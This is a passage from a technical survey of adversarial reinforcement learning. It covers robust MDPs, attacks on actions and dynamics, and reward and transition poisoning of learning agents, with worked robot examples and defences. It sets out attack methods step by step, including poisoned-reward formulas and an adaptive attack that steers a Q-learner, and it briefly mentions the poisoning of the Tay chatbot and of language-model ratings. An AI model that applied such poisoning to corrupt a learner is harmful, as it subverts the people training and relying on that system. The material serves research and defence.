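The 2020 paper left open whether memory would restore a policy that is best from every state. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* that it does not always. Their proof uses the three-state game from the 2020 paper, in which the attacker can show the agent any state. In state 1, action A gives no reward and leaves the agent there, while action B gives a reward of 1 and moves it to state 2. In states 2 and 3, A gives a reward of 1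 and B gives none. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always chooses A has the maximum value of 100 from states 2 and 3, but 0 from state 1. An agent that chooses by coin flip at each step has a value of 50 from every state.

A policy that was best everywhere would have to earn 100 from state 3 and at least 50 from state 1. To earn anything from state 1, it must sometimes try B after seeing "state 1" several times in a row. But an attacker can show the same sequence to an agent that is really in state 3. The agent will then sometimes try B there, so its value from state 3 falls below 100.

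The proof assumes that the agent remembers its observations and actions but does not see its rewards, which is realistic for an agent in use. An agent that saw its rewards could choose A once, learn whether it had started in state 1, and act correctly from then on. It would lose one step's reward in state 1 and nothing elsewhere. In the L and R example, memory would not help even an agent that saw its rewards, because each state is independent of everything before it.

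An optimal policy exists if the probabilities of the starting states are known. Kaplowitz and colleagues approximate it by converting the SA-MDP into a game in which one player sees everything and the other sees only the reports. Their algorithm narrows the gap between a lower and an upper bound on the game's value until it is small enough.

The experiment used a version of the Atari game Freeway with 12 decisions. The agent could play the standard game perfectly without looking at the screen, so this version added two possible starting positions that the attacker could make look alike. The value was 0.857 without an attack, 0.759 when both players were memoryless and 0.817 when both had memory. Giving both players memory therefore recovered about 59 per cent of the loss from the memoryless attack.

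In a second game, which they constructed for the purpose, the value fell from 0.25 when neither player had memory to 0 when both did. They conclude that memory can leave the agent worse off, but it cannot reduce the return that an agent can guarantee against an attacker who knows its policy. The agent can ignore its memory, and the attacker's memory is then useless too, because the best attack on a memoryless policy depends only on the current state. The 0.25 seems to depend on the attacker having to use the same strategy whichever first move the agent made.

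The algorithm is still far from handling problems as large as the robot tasks. A random game with 10 steps and four actions took 2,200 seconds to solve, and every two additional steps multiplied the time by 20 to 30.

### Whether robustness costs ordinary performance

In the L and R example, an agent that follows the label earns 10 when nobody attacks, while one that guarantees 5 against every attack earns only 5. No training method can make the agent robust without this loss of reward, because the label is the only useful information and the attacker controls it completely.

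Li and others argued in a 2024 paper that most practical tasks do not have this conflict. Their model, the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP, lets the attacker show in state s only observations that have the same best action as s. An agent with the best ordinary policy therefore takes the right action whatever the attacker shows it, so that policy is also the best robust policy from every state.

The conclusion follows easily from the assumption, so the disagreement is about how often the assumption holds. It is plausible for tiny changes to a game screen. In Pong, for example, the ball stays in the same place, so the best move is usually the same. The assumption fails near any point where the best action changes, because a perturbation set of fixed size will contain states on both sides of that point. It also looks doubtful for robots with continuous actions, because the best force on a joint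 may vary slightly with every change in position. The standard robot experiments use perturbation sets of fixed size, and nothing ensures that these satisfy the assumption.

Even when a policy could in principle be both optimal and robust, training may not find it. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, compared ordinary PPO with a version that maximises the return under the worst attacker. When there was no attack, the worst-case version's return was between 32 per cent (on Hopper) and 72 per cent (on HalfCheetah) lower than that of ordinary PPO.

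Training against the strongest attacker can get stuck on policies that are robust but poor. One proposed explanation is that policy gradient methods improve a policy in small steps and stop where no small step helps. Under the strongest attacker, a fragile policy has a very low return even if it is close to an excellent one, so the route from a mediocre policy to a good one may pass through policies with very low returns. In a problem with only two states and two actions, training from about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor solution of this kind.

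BARPO trains against a weaker attacker, which looks for the observation that changes the policy most instead of the one that lowers the return most. Compared with worst-case training, this alone raised the attack-free return by 75 to 156 per cent and also improved the worst-case return on all four tasks. The full version, BAR-PPO, adds some ordinary training.

The table compares these methods with the penalty, RADIAL and WocaR. WocaR, by Liang and others, estimates worst-case values during training. Li and colleagues trained 17 agents with each method they compared against BAR-PPO and reported median performance. The first number in each cell is the average return without an attack, and the second is the lowest average return across six attacks.

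| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Worst-case training | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| Penalty | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
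| BAR-PPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

BAR-PPO had the highest worst-case return on every task, and its return without an attack was never more than 7 per cent below that of ordinary PPO. Its lead on Hopper is too small to be strong evidence of an advantage, given how much returns varied between episodes. The comparison also omits the 2021 agents that combined a learned attacker, memory and the penalty. Their published returns are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues used a newer and often stronger attack. On Walker2d, this attack reduced the return of the agent trained with the penalty to 997, while the other five attacks left it at 2,775 or more.

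Whether robustness is worth a loss of ordinary performance depends on how often attacks happen. On HalfCheetah, worst-case training gives a higher average return than ordinary PPO only if an attacker is present in more than about 74 per cent of runs. For BAR-PPO, the figure is about 6 per cent. This calculation assumes that every attack is as damaging as the worst of the six and that only average return matters. A developer who wants to avoid rare disasters would accept robust training at lower rates of attack.

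The size of the loss also depends on the ordinary agent used for comparison. Without an attack, the 2021 study's ordinary PPO agent earned 7,117 on HalfCheetah, while the one that Li and colleagues trained earned 5,048. BAR-PPO's 4,837 is 4 per cent below Li and colleagues' figure but 32 per cent below the 2021 study's. The two studies trained their agents separately, so the comparison is rough, but robustness may still reduce performance considerably on this task.

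Some robust agents do better than ordinary ones even without an attack. In the 2020 experiments, the penalty raised the return on Humanoid from 5,271 to 6,401. On HalfCheetah, the same penalty roughly halved the return in the 2021 study, from 7,117 to 3,632, but reduced it by only 5 per cent in the 2025 study. The penalty's weight also affects the return. With the largest weight that the 2021 study tried on Hopper, the return without an attack fell to 1,436.

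## Attacks on actions and on the environment's dynamics

An agent can observe its surroundings correctly, choose the right action and still fail because something interferes between the choice and its outcome. An attacker might alter the commands that reach a robot's motors, or make the floor slippery. Worn joints, gusts of wind and inaccurate simulators have similar effects. This section covers interference with a trained policy. Changing the dynamics during training to teach the agent a particular policy is a form of poisoning.

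### Replacing an action

Suppose an attacker replaces the robot's chosen speed with reckless at a random 20 per cent of working steps. A robot that chooses fast then earns an expected reward of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 per working step, and breaks with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. Its value is the same as if there were no attack but choosing fast had this expected reward and probability of breaking.

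| Robot's choice | Reward, normal / attacked | Probability of breaking, normal / attacked | Value, normal / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 / 1.4 | 0 / 0.18 | 10 / 5.08 |
| Fast | 2 / 2.2 | 0.1 / 0.26 | 14.22 / 8.35 |
| Reckless | 3 / 3 | 0.9 / 0.9 | −5.80 / −5.80 |

In general, if the attacker substitutes action b with probability α, the agent faces an MDP with these rewards and transitions:

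r′(s, a) = (1 − α) r(s, a) + α r(s, b)

T′(s′ | s, a) = (1 − α) T(s′ | s, a) + α T(s′ | s, b)

This limits the attacker in two ways. First, every action in a state moves the same fraction of the way towards b, so the attacker cannot make fast more dangerous without also making slow more dangerous. Second, the reward and the transition must come from the same substitute. An attacker who could combine the reward of slow with the breaking probability of reckless would reduce the value of fast to 5.11.

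Fast remains the best choice under this attack. Compared with slow, it earns 1 more in immediate reward but raises the chance of a breakdown by 0.1. Being broken is worth 5 + 0.1W less than working, where W is the value of the Working state. The attack lowers W, so this gap shrinks from 6.42 to 5.83 and the extra risk becomes slightly more worthwhile. The same argument holds for any α below 1.

### Two models of unreliable actions

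Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two models of such attacks. In the probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP), an attacker takes control with probability α at each step and performs the worst possible action, as in the robot example. They compare this to somebody suddenly pushing a robot. In the noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP), actions are numbers, such as the force on a joint, and the environment receives a mixture of the agent's action a and the attacker's action b:

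(1 − α)a + αb

This is more like a constant opposing force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than its designers expected.

The two models require different kinds of policy. In the PR-MDP, the environment receives either the agent's action or the attacker's, so each side's contribution to the expected return is separate. Neither side gains by hiding its choice, and some deterministic, memoryless policy is always optimal. In the NR-MDP, the two actions combine, and the agent may do better by randomising its actions.

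For example, suppose a robot on a railway track can push itself left or right with a force of up to 1, and its reward is its distance from the track after one step. The attacker can also push in either direction, and α is 0.1. If the robot always pushes right, the attacker pushes left and the robot ends up 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from the track. If the robot picks its direction by coin flip, the attacker's push helps as often as it hinders, and the average distance is 0.9. Randomising helps only if the attacker has to act before seeing the coin flip.

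Tessler and colleagues prove that the PR-MDP is a special case of the robust MDP, described below. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) notes that the PR-MDP is also closely related to uncertainty sets based on total variation distance, the measure that Zhang and colleagues used to bound the damage from false observations. Replacing actions with probability α changes the distribution of executed actions by a total variation distance of at most α.

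### Greedy and look-ahead attacks

An attacker of a continuous system must decide how to divide a limited budget among motors and across time steps. The budget may represent the energy needed to move a motor, or the largest change that would go unnoticed. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) compares two white-box attacks, both of which require access to the victim's network, action signals and training environment.

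The greedy attack adds a change of size at most b to the action at every step. With each change, the attacker tries to minimise the victim's total reward, assuming that no further attacks will follow. The attacker does not know how each action truly affects that total, so it uses the victim's own network as a guide. For a Q-network, it looks for actions with low estimated value. For a PPO agent, it looks for actions with low probability under the policy, since a trained policy usually gives good actions a high probability.

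The look-ahead attack has a total budget B for a window of H steps. It proceeds as follows:

1. It simulates the victim in a copy of the environment until the end of the window, and calculates a change for each simulated step.
2. It scales these changes to fit the total budget, which gives more of the budget to some steps than to others.
3. It applies the first change to the real victim, subtracts its size from the budget, and plans again for the steps that remain.

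With a budget of 5 and a window of five steps, the greedy attack can make a change of 1 at each step, while the look-ahead attack could use the whole budget on a single step. The published algorithm simulates future steps using the victim's unaltered actions, so it can find where on the victim's expected path a change would matter most. However, it does not plan a series of changes that build on each other.

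Lee and colleagues tested the attacks on a PPO agent controlling a simulated lunar lander, with ten episodes for each setting. With a budget of 3 over five steps, only the look-ahead attack reduced the agent's reward. With a budget of 5, the greedy attack reduced it visibly and the look-ahead attack reduced it severely. The difference shrank at larger budgets, where both attacks did close to the maximum damage. Testing with only the greedy attack and a small budget would therefore have made the agent look safer than it was.

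The look-ahead attack usually used more of its budget on the lander's vertical thrust than on its sideways thrust. In one episode, the lander touched down, rose again and hovered until time ran out, wasting fuel. Lee and colleagues suggest using such patterns to identify which motors most need protection.

### Robust MDPs

An attack on actions can only make the environment respond as it would to some other available action. A change in the dynamics, such as a slippery floor, can alter the result of every action in ways that swapping one action for another cannot reproduce. Robust MDPs cover these broader changes.

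They originated in operations research, as a response to estimation error. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, observe that optimal policies can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which are often far from accurate. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2005, addresses the same problem. Both replace the single distribution T(· | s, a) with a set of possible distributions U(s, a), called the uncertainty set. The best policy is the one with the highest value under the worst distributions in these sets:

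V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′) ]

This is the Bellman optimality equation with one addition, the minimum over P.

Suppose the robot's designers know only that going fast breaks it with a probability between 0.05 and 0.3. Always going fast is worth 16.99 at the lower end of this range and 5.12 at the upper end. Going slow is worth 10 at both ends, so it is the robust choice. The robust choice depends only on the upper end of the range, and it switches from fast to slow when that end passes 0.185, the probability from the first section at which the two speeds are equally good.

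Under the substitution attack, going fast broke the robot with probability 0.26 but was still the best choice, because going slow had become dangerous too. Here only the fast action is uncertain, so the robot can avoid the risk by going slow.

The result depends on how the designers choose the range. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2010) derives it from past observations of the system. The method constructs a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, and then finds the policy with the best worst case over that region. If the robot broke 2 times in 20 fast steps, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of breaking runs from about 0.01 to 0.32, and slow is the robust choice. If it broke 10 times in 100, the interval narrows to about 0.05 to 0.18, and fast is the robust choice, with a worst-case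 value of about 10.4.

More data can therefore make a robust policy less cautious. But this guarantee covers only errors in estimating a fixed environment, so it does not apply if someone changes the environment, for example by oiling the floor, after the designers have collected their data.

### Why independent uncertainty makes planning easier

The robust Bellman equation assumes rectangularity, which means that the worst distribution for one state and action does not restrict the worst distribution for any other. Iyengar proves that, under this assumption, the main results about ordinary MDPs carry over to robust ones. A planner can solve the equation by applying its right-hand side repeatedly, as with an ordinary MDP, and for some common sets of distributions the extra computation is small. Nilim and El Ghaoui also prove that the agent's best guaranteed value is the same whether the agent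 commits to a policy before or after the environment's worst case is fixed.

Rectangularity can exaggerate the danger when the uncertainties are linked. Suppose a robot has to go through two doors in turn to earn a reward of 1, and the run ends if a door does not open. One door always opens and the other is stiff and opens half the time, but the designers don't know which is which. Ignoring discounting, the route is worth 0.5 whichever door is stiff. A rectangular set must let each door be stiff independently, so in its worst case both doors are stiff and the route is worth 0.25. If the robot could take a guaranteed reward of 0.4 instead, a planner that maximised the worst-case value over this set would choose it, although the route is worth 0.5 in both situations the designers consider possible.

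A planner that accounts for the link between the doors cannot work out the worst case one state at a time, because the worst assumption about the second door depends on its assumption about the first. For general uncertainty sets, even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard. The best policy may also need memory, because experience in one state gives information about another. A robot that could try each door several times would learn that the second was sound if the first failed.

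Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) show that only two kinds of uncertainty set are tractable without any assumption about the rewards. In one, the uncertainty is independent for each state and action, and in the other, it is independent for each state but can be linked across the actions within a state. Neither kind fits a factor that affects many states at once, such as the weather.

Whether rectangularity is too pessimistic depends on the source of the uncertainty. Li and Shapiro (2023) distinguish a static formulation from a game formulation and examine how rectangularity connects them. In the static version, the environment's transition probabilities are unknown but fixed, and the two doors are worth 0.5. In the game version, an opponent can choose new probabilities at each step. The opponent can therefore make each door stiff just before the robot reaches it, so the correct value is 0.25.

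### Why smooth policies don't solve the problem

The penalty in the previous section helps against false observations because such observations do harm only by changing the agent's choice of action. Changed dynamics can do harm even if the choice stays the same. A robot that always goes fast has a smooth policy, since it ignores its observations, but raising the probability of breaking from 0.1 to 0.3 still reduces the policy's value from 14.22 to 5.12. Too much smoothing could even harm a robot that has to react sharply when it starts to slip.

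An agent is safe from small changes to its actions if its action values vary smoothly, so that actions close to the chosen one have similar values. A car driving along the edge of a cliff cannot tolerate the small steering errors that it could tolerate in the middle of a lane, even if its policy responds smoothly to the camera. Larger changes to the dynamics may require the agent to take a different route, or to notice the change and adapt.

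### Training against a disturbing opponent

Robust planning becomes impractical when the states are the positions and speeds of a robot's joints and the policy is a neural network. In 2017, Pinto and others introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which replaces the uncertainty set with a second agent. This opponent learns to apply forces to a simulated robot and is rewarded when the robot does badly. The two agents take turns learning, much as in the later work on observations.

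Tessler and colleagues accepted that the approach seemed to work, but objected that it needed control of a simulator and had no theoretical guarantees. In their own method, the opponent acts through the robot's motors, and the designer only has to specify α. For the PR-MDP, they proved that a version of the training converges to the optimal value if every calculation is exact, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

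They tested the method on simulated robots using DDPG, a policy gradient method for continuous actions. In most tasks, agents trained under either model did better than ordinary DDPG, even without disturbances. The PR-MDP agent did worse on a pole-balancing task. One proposed explanation is that too strong an opponent prevents the agent from learning to balance. The main tests used random actions and robots with altered masses, so they measured robustness to disturbances but not to an attacker looking for weaknesses.

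Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, found much worse results for this kind of training. Their own method has no separate opponent. Instead, a second value network estimates the return under the strongest attack that changes each component of the action by at most ε. For a deterministic policy, it learns to satisfy

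Q_adv(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) min over δ of Q_adv(s′, π(s′) + δ)

where δ is the attacker's change to the next action. Because Q_adv appears on both sides, the estimate includes all later attacks as well as the next one.

The agent then learns to increase a weighted average of its ordinary action value and Q_adv. When the two goals would change the network's parameters in conflicting directions, the method removes the conflicting part of each update. Without this step, the return on Ant under the strongest attack fell from 2,853 to 2,127.

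The table shows results for TD3, a successor to DDPG. The first number in each cell is the average return without an attack, and the second is the return under the strongest of four attacks, for which Nie and colleagues trained a separate Q_adv against each finished policy. The third row gives the better of the two models by Tessler and colleagues.

| Training method | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
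|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TD3 | 5,548 / 719 | 3,953 / 740 | 3,155 / 621 | 9,745 / 2,941 |
| Random noise added to actions | 5,330 / 2,130 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,887 / 778 | 11,167 / 2,902 |
| PR-MDP or NR-MDP | 705 / 56 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 2,865 / 806 | 1,461 / 676 |
| Optimal-adversary-aware TD3 | 6,228 / 2,853 | 4,725 / 1,172 | 3,618 / 914 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

The new method had the highest average in every column, with and without an attack, but its advantage under attack was sometimes small. On Walker2d, it beat training with random noise by 108, while the reported errors were above 300 for both. On HalfCheetah, it kept 27 per cent of its normal return under the strongest attack, compared with 30 per cent for ordinary TD3. It earned more under attack mainly because its return was already higher without one.

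The evidence is stronger for PPO. Under the strongest attack, the method raised the return from 1,473 to 2,575 on Hopper, from 1,319 to 1,936 on Walker2d, and from −114 to 523 on Ant. It also raised the return on all three when there was no attack.

The poor results for the PR-MDP and NR-MDP conflict with those that Tessler and colleagues reported. This may be partly because they chose their settings on Hopper and used them on other tasks. In the later comparison, their approach lost least on Hopper. The later results show that an opponent with poorly chosen strength can ruin ordinary performance, but they don't show that training with an opponent always fails, since the two studies also used different base algorithms.

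### Excessive caution

A policy designed for the worst case can lose a lot of value when the worst case does not happen. If the true probability of breaking is 0.1, the robot that goes slow because the probability might be 0.3 loses 4.22 of a possible 14.22. If the probability must be either 0.1 or 0.3, going slow has the higher average value only if the chance that it is 0.3 is more than about 46 per cent. The factory in the first section, which needed a value of at least 12, could rely on going fast only if it showed that the probability of breaking is no higher than about 0.143.

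*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this problem is especially serious with rectangular sets, because the attacker can choose the worst disturbance in every state. Earlier researchers responded by shrinking the uncertainty set, limiting when attacks can occur or restricting how disturbances change over time. BARPO's weaker attacker, described in the previous section, is a related idea. Schott and colleagues instead adjust the strength of the attack to the agent's situation.

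Their example is a narrow bridge. If the agent can take another route at little cost, strong attacks near the bridge usefully teach it to stay away. If it has to cross, the same attacks make the task impossible and the agent learns nothing. The attacker must therefore leave the agent a chosen share c of what the strongest attack would take away. For every state and action, the best policy against the permitted attack must achieve at least

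Q_worst + c(Q_normal − Q_worst)

Here Q_normal is the best action value without an attack, and Q_worst is the best action value against the strongest attack.

In the robot example, the Working state has a value of 14.22 normally and 10 in the worst case. With c = 0.5, the attacker must leave the robot able to earn at least 12.11. The attacker can therefore raise the probability of breaking at full speed only to about 0.141, and Fast is still the best choice at that probability.

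Schott and colleagues illustrate the effect on a grid with a goal and several cells that end the run with a reward of −1. With a fairly large uncertainty set, an agent using ordinary robust planning avoided the path to the goal. With c = 0.3, the agent took a route to the goal while allowing for some disturbance.

The restriction can also prevent the agent from learning about a real danger. For any c above 0, the attacker must leave the robot able to earn more than 10, which is possible only if going fast is still better than going slow. The robot would therefore never learn to go slow, even if the true probability of breaking were 0.3. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the normal ranking of actions does not teach an agent to prefer safer routes. They show that their attacks can change the preferred route, but only if the uncertainty set has a suitable size and shape, so designers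 still have to decide which dangers are realistic.

For neural networks, the method trains a value network to predict the return at each attack strength, and usually keeps the attack below the largest strength that preserves the required share. Schott and colleagues started from a trained HalfCheetah agent and compared this method with training against attacks of fixed or random strength. Agents trained at a fixed strength did well mainly against attacks of that strength. The agent trained with c = 0.6 earned more than the others at every attack strength tested, and also without an attack. The experiment used only three random seeds for each setting. It also attacked only observations, so the grid is the only evidence that the method reduces excessive caution about changed dynamics.

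## Corrupted rewards and poisoned training

Poisoning changes what the agent learns, so the damage can last after the attacker has left, whereas an attack on a finished policy works only while the attacker is interfering. Poisoning can also be easy to carry out, because many systems take their rewards from the public. For example, a recommendation system may treat clicks as rewards, and anyone can click. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) cites the real case of the chatbot Tay, which a group of Twitter users deliberately taught to make misogynistic and racist remarks shortly after its release. (The lead author is not the Zhang who introduced the SA-MDP.) People's ratings of a language model's answers are open to similar abuse.

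### Making a chosen policy look best

Suppose the robot learns by Q-learning, and an attacker wants it to go slow. If going fast gives a reward of r, always going fast is worth (r − 0.45) / 0.109. This equals 10, the value of always going slow, when r is 1.54. If the attacker reports a reward below 1.54 for going fast instead of the true 2, always going slow looks better. The robot learns to go slow, and the true value of its policy falls from 14.22 to 10.

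Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, state the general problem. The attacker has a target policy π† and looks for poisoned rewards R̂ that

minimise ‖R̂ − R‖ₚ

subject to ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other deterministic policy π

Here R is the true reward function, and the norm is the attack cost from the section on threat models. The score ρ(π) is the average reward per step that policy π earns under the poisoned rewards. An extended version of the work, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), also covers discounted problems, where the score is 1 − γ times the expected return. The margin ε rules out ties. A larger margin raises the attack cost but makes the learner stray from the target less often.

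Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to check the policies that differ from the target policy in a single state. With 10 states and four actions, this cuts the number of constraints from 1,048,575, one for each alternative to the target, to 30. The rest of the problem is also easy if the attacker changes only rewards. Rewards don't affect how often a given policy visits each state, so every policy's score is a weighted sum of rewards with known weights. The constraints are then linear, and a solution always exists.

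An attacker who leaves the target's own rewards alone can calculate the answer directly. For each state s and each action a that the target does not choose there, the attacker cuts the reward by

[ ρ(π′) − ρ(π†) + ε ] / μ(s)

or by nothing if this is negative. The policy π′ takes a in s and follows the target elsewhere, μ(s) is the share of its time that it spends in s, and both scores use the true rewards. In the robot example, fast has a score of 1.422 and slow has a score of 1. A robot that always goes fast spends 91.7 per cent of its (discounted) time working. With ε = 0.1, which is a difference of 1 in value, the cut is 0.522 / 0.917 = 0.569, and the poisoned reward is 1.431.

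A worse target requires a larger change to the rewards. To make reckless look best, even with no margin, the attacker has to cut the reward for fast from 2 to −0.18 and the reward for slow from 1 to −0.58. The total change is 3.76, compared with 0.46 when the target is slow. The change required therefore depends on how far the target falls short of the policies closest to it. Rakhsha and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change any reward attack needs, but the bound shrinks to zero if two actions lead to entirely different states, so it often guarantees a defender little.

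### Paying only when the agent disobeys

In theory, an attacker can make a smaller change by raising the reward for slow than by cutting the reward for fast, since an increase of 0.42 has the same effect as a cut of 0.46. An attacker who wants only to minimise the largest single change can raise the reward for slow and cut the reward for fast by 0.22 each.

These alternatives require a lot of tampering against an agent that is still learning. Once the robot has learned to go slow, it collects the raised reward at every step, so the attacker has to keep altering the reward. An attacker who changes only the reward for going fast has to intervene only when the robot tries it. A good learning algorithm tries inferior actions less and less often, and going fast now looks inferior, so the average change to the reward per step falls towards zero. The attacker therefore has to change less when the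 algorithm is better at finding the best policy.

Rakhsha and colleagues tested this on a chain of four states with two actions, using a learner with a proven limit on how often it chooses inferior actions. The attacks that did not change the target's rewards made the learner follow the target, and their average cost fell over time. The total cost of the other attacks grew in proportion to time. For both kinds of attack, the attacker needed to know the true rewards and transitions but not the learning algorithm.

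### Poisoning the transitions

An attacker can sometimes change the transitions more easily than the rewards. In inventory management, for example, supply and demand determine the next state, so a competitor could change the transitions by placing and cancelling orders. In the robot example, an attacker could raise the robot's probability of breaking when it goes fast from 0.1 to just over 0.185 during training. The robot would again learn to go slow, and would keep doing so after the attack stopped.

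The extended paper combines both kinds of change in a single cost. For each state and action, the attacker pays

C_r |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| + C_p Σ |T̂(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a)|

where C_r and C_p are the prices of changing rewards and transitions, and the sum runs over next states. The total cost is the p-norm of these amounts. In the robot example, moving a probability of 0.085 from Working to Broken changes the transitions by 0.17 in total, since one probability falls and the other rises. The attacker prefers this to cutting the reward by 0.46 if C_p is less than 2.7 times C_r.

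Attacks on transitions have limits that attacks on rewards don't. If every action in every state gives the same reward, no change in the transitions can make one policy better than another. In the four-state chain, attacks on rewards always succeeded, while attacks on transitions became impossible once the margin exceeded 0.85. Attacks on transitions are also harder to compute, because changing the transitions changes how often each policy visits each state. With 100 states, Rakhsha and colleagues needed less than a second to find an attack on rewards and 157 seconds to find an approximate one on transitions. Finding an attack on transitions that left the target's own transitions unchanged took about a second.

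### How large a change the attacker needs

Zhang, Ma and colleagues instead let the attacker change every reward, but never by more than Δ. They prove that each entry in a Q-learning agent's table eventually stays within Δ / (1 − γ) of its true value. The attacker can therefore reverse the agent's ranking of two actions only if their true values differ by no more than twice this amount.

In the robot example, the values of fast and slow differ by 0.42, so the robot is certain to learn to go fast if Δ is below 0.021. The theory also guarantees that an attack will succeed if Δ is above 0.40. Neither threshold is tight, since changing both rewards by a little over 0.22 is enough. The two theorems don't show whether a cleverer attack could succeed with smaller changes.

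They suggest designing rewards so that the best action in each state is much better than the others. This could help if the attacker's limit is fixed, such as when a user can give a product at most five stars. But multiplying every reward by ten doesn't help if the attacker's changes grow with them. A designer also can't always choose the gap between actions. For example, the robot's two speeds are close in value because of how often it breaks and how long repairs take.

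### Why adapting to the learner is faster

The attacks described so far use a fixed set of poisoned rewards. The attacker then waits for the agent to learn from them, which may take a long time if the agent rarely visits the states that matter.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of five squares. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 1. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it is on the leftmost square, but otherwise to go right as usual. The agent explores by choosing a random action 10 per cent of the time, so an agent that prefers to go right goes left on only 5 per cent of its moves. To reach the leftmost square, it has to make several of these unlikely moves close together. Each extra square multiplies the expected time to get there by about 19.

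An attacker who can see the agent's Q-table doesn't have to wait. The adaptive attack proceeds as follows:

1. It ranks the states in which it wants to control the agent, starting with the one farthest from the agent's starting point.
2. It temporarily rewards the moves that lead to the first state on the list, so that the agent goes there.
3. In that state, it changes the rewards until the agent prefers the target action.
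4. It moves on to the next state, without disturbing what the agent has already learned in the earlier ones.

Starting with the farthest state matters because an agent that the attacker first taught to go right from the second square would have trouble reaching the leftmost one.

The cost here is the number of steps at which the agent's table still disagrees with the target. If Δ is large enough for the attacker to make every change it wants, the expected number is at most

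k|S||A|H / (1 − q) + [ |A| / (1 − q) ] (|A| / q)ᵏ D

where k is the number of target states, H is the maximum length of an episode and q is the probability of a random action. D is the longest expected journey between any two states for an agent that takes the best route but still explores. In grid worlds, D grows no faster than the square of the number of states. The bound is then polynomial in the number of states, provided that H grows no faster than |S| and k grows no faster than its logarithm. That proviso is important. With two actions and q = 0.1, each additional target state multiplies the last term by 20.

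For a fixed attack, the corresponding bound is exponential in the number of states, but it is an upper bound, so it does not prove that every fixed attack is slow. The evidence that adapting helps comes partly from experiments on rows of 3 to 12 squares, with Δ = 2 for every attack. The cost of the best fixed attack found grew roughly exponentially with the length of the row, while that of the adaptive attacks grew linearly.

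On the five-square row, a fixed attack with Δ = 0.2 took about 9,430 steps, and the adaptive attack with Δ = 1 took about 30. Comparing these figures exaggerates the benefit of adapting, because the adaptive attacker could also change rewards by five times as much. At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones. A change of 1 is as large as the reward for reaching the goal, so a developer who looked at the rewards would probably notice it.

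The change an attacker needs to reverse a preference in a single update is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The agents in these experiments had a constant rate of 0.9, so each new reward almost replaced what they had learned before. The usual proofs that Q-learning converges require the rate to shrink over time. If it did, an attacker who arrived late in training would need much larger changes to work as quickly.

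An attacker can also learn how to adapt. Zhang, Ma and colleagues treated the attack as an MDP whose state includes the victim's Q-table, much like the meta-MDP, and trained an attacker on it with TD3. TD3 alone never achieved the whole target policy, probably because it rarely found some of the target states. It succeeded when it started from the hand-designed attack, and in one 10 × 10 grid it cut the time from about 1,000 steps to 500.

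### Planning for the worst true reward

An agent that knows its rewards may have been poisoned can try to infer the original rewards. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) bases a defence on the assumption that the attacker makes the smallest change, measured by the 2-norm, that gives the target policy a margin of ε over the alternatives. Such an attacker stops once the target leads by exactly ε, so the attacker may have pushed down any alternative that trails by exactly that margin.

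Suppose the attacker wants the robot to go slow with ε = 0.1. The smallest attack under the 2-norm raises the reward for slow to 1.28, cuts the reward for fast to 1.74 and changes the reward for repair very slightly. Slow now appears to be worth 12.82 and fast 11.82, a gap of exactly 1 in value, or 0.1 in score. The robot can infer that either nobody has changed the rewards or fast is better than it looks, possibly by a lot.

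The defence selects the policy with the best guaranteed score over all the true reward functions that could have led to the poisoned one. For the robot, this policy goes fast on 52 per cent of its working steps and slow on the rest. Its value is 12.28 whichever of these reward functions is the true one. The attack would otherwise have reduced the robot's value to 10, so the defence recovers a little over half of the loss. If there was no attack, the defence lowers the robot's value by 0.54, because always going slow would have been worth 12.82.

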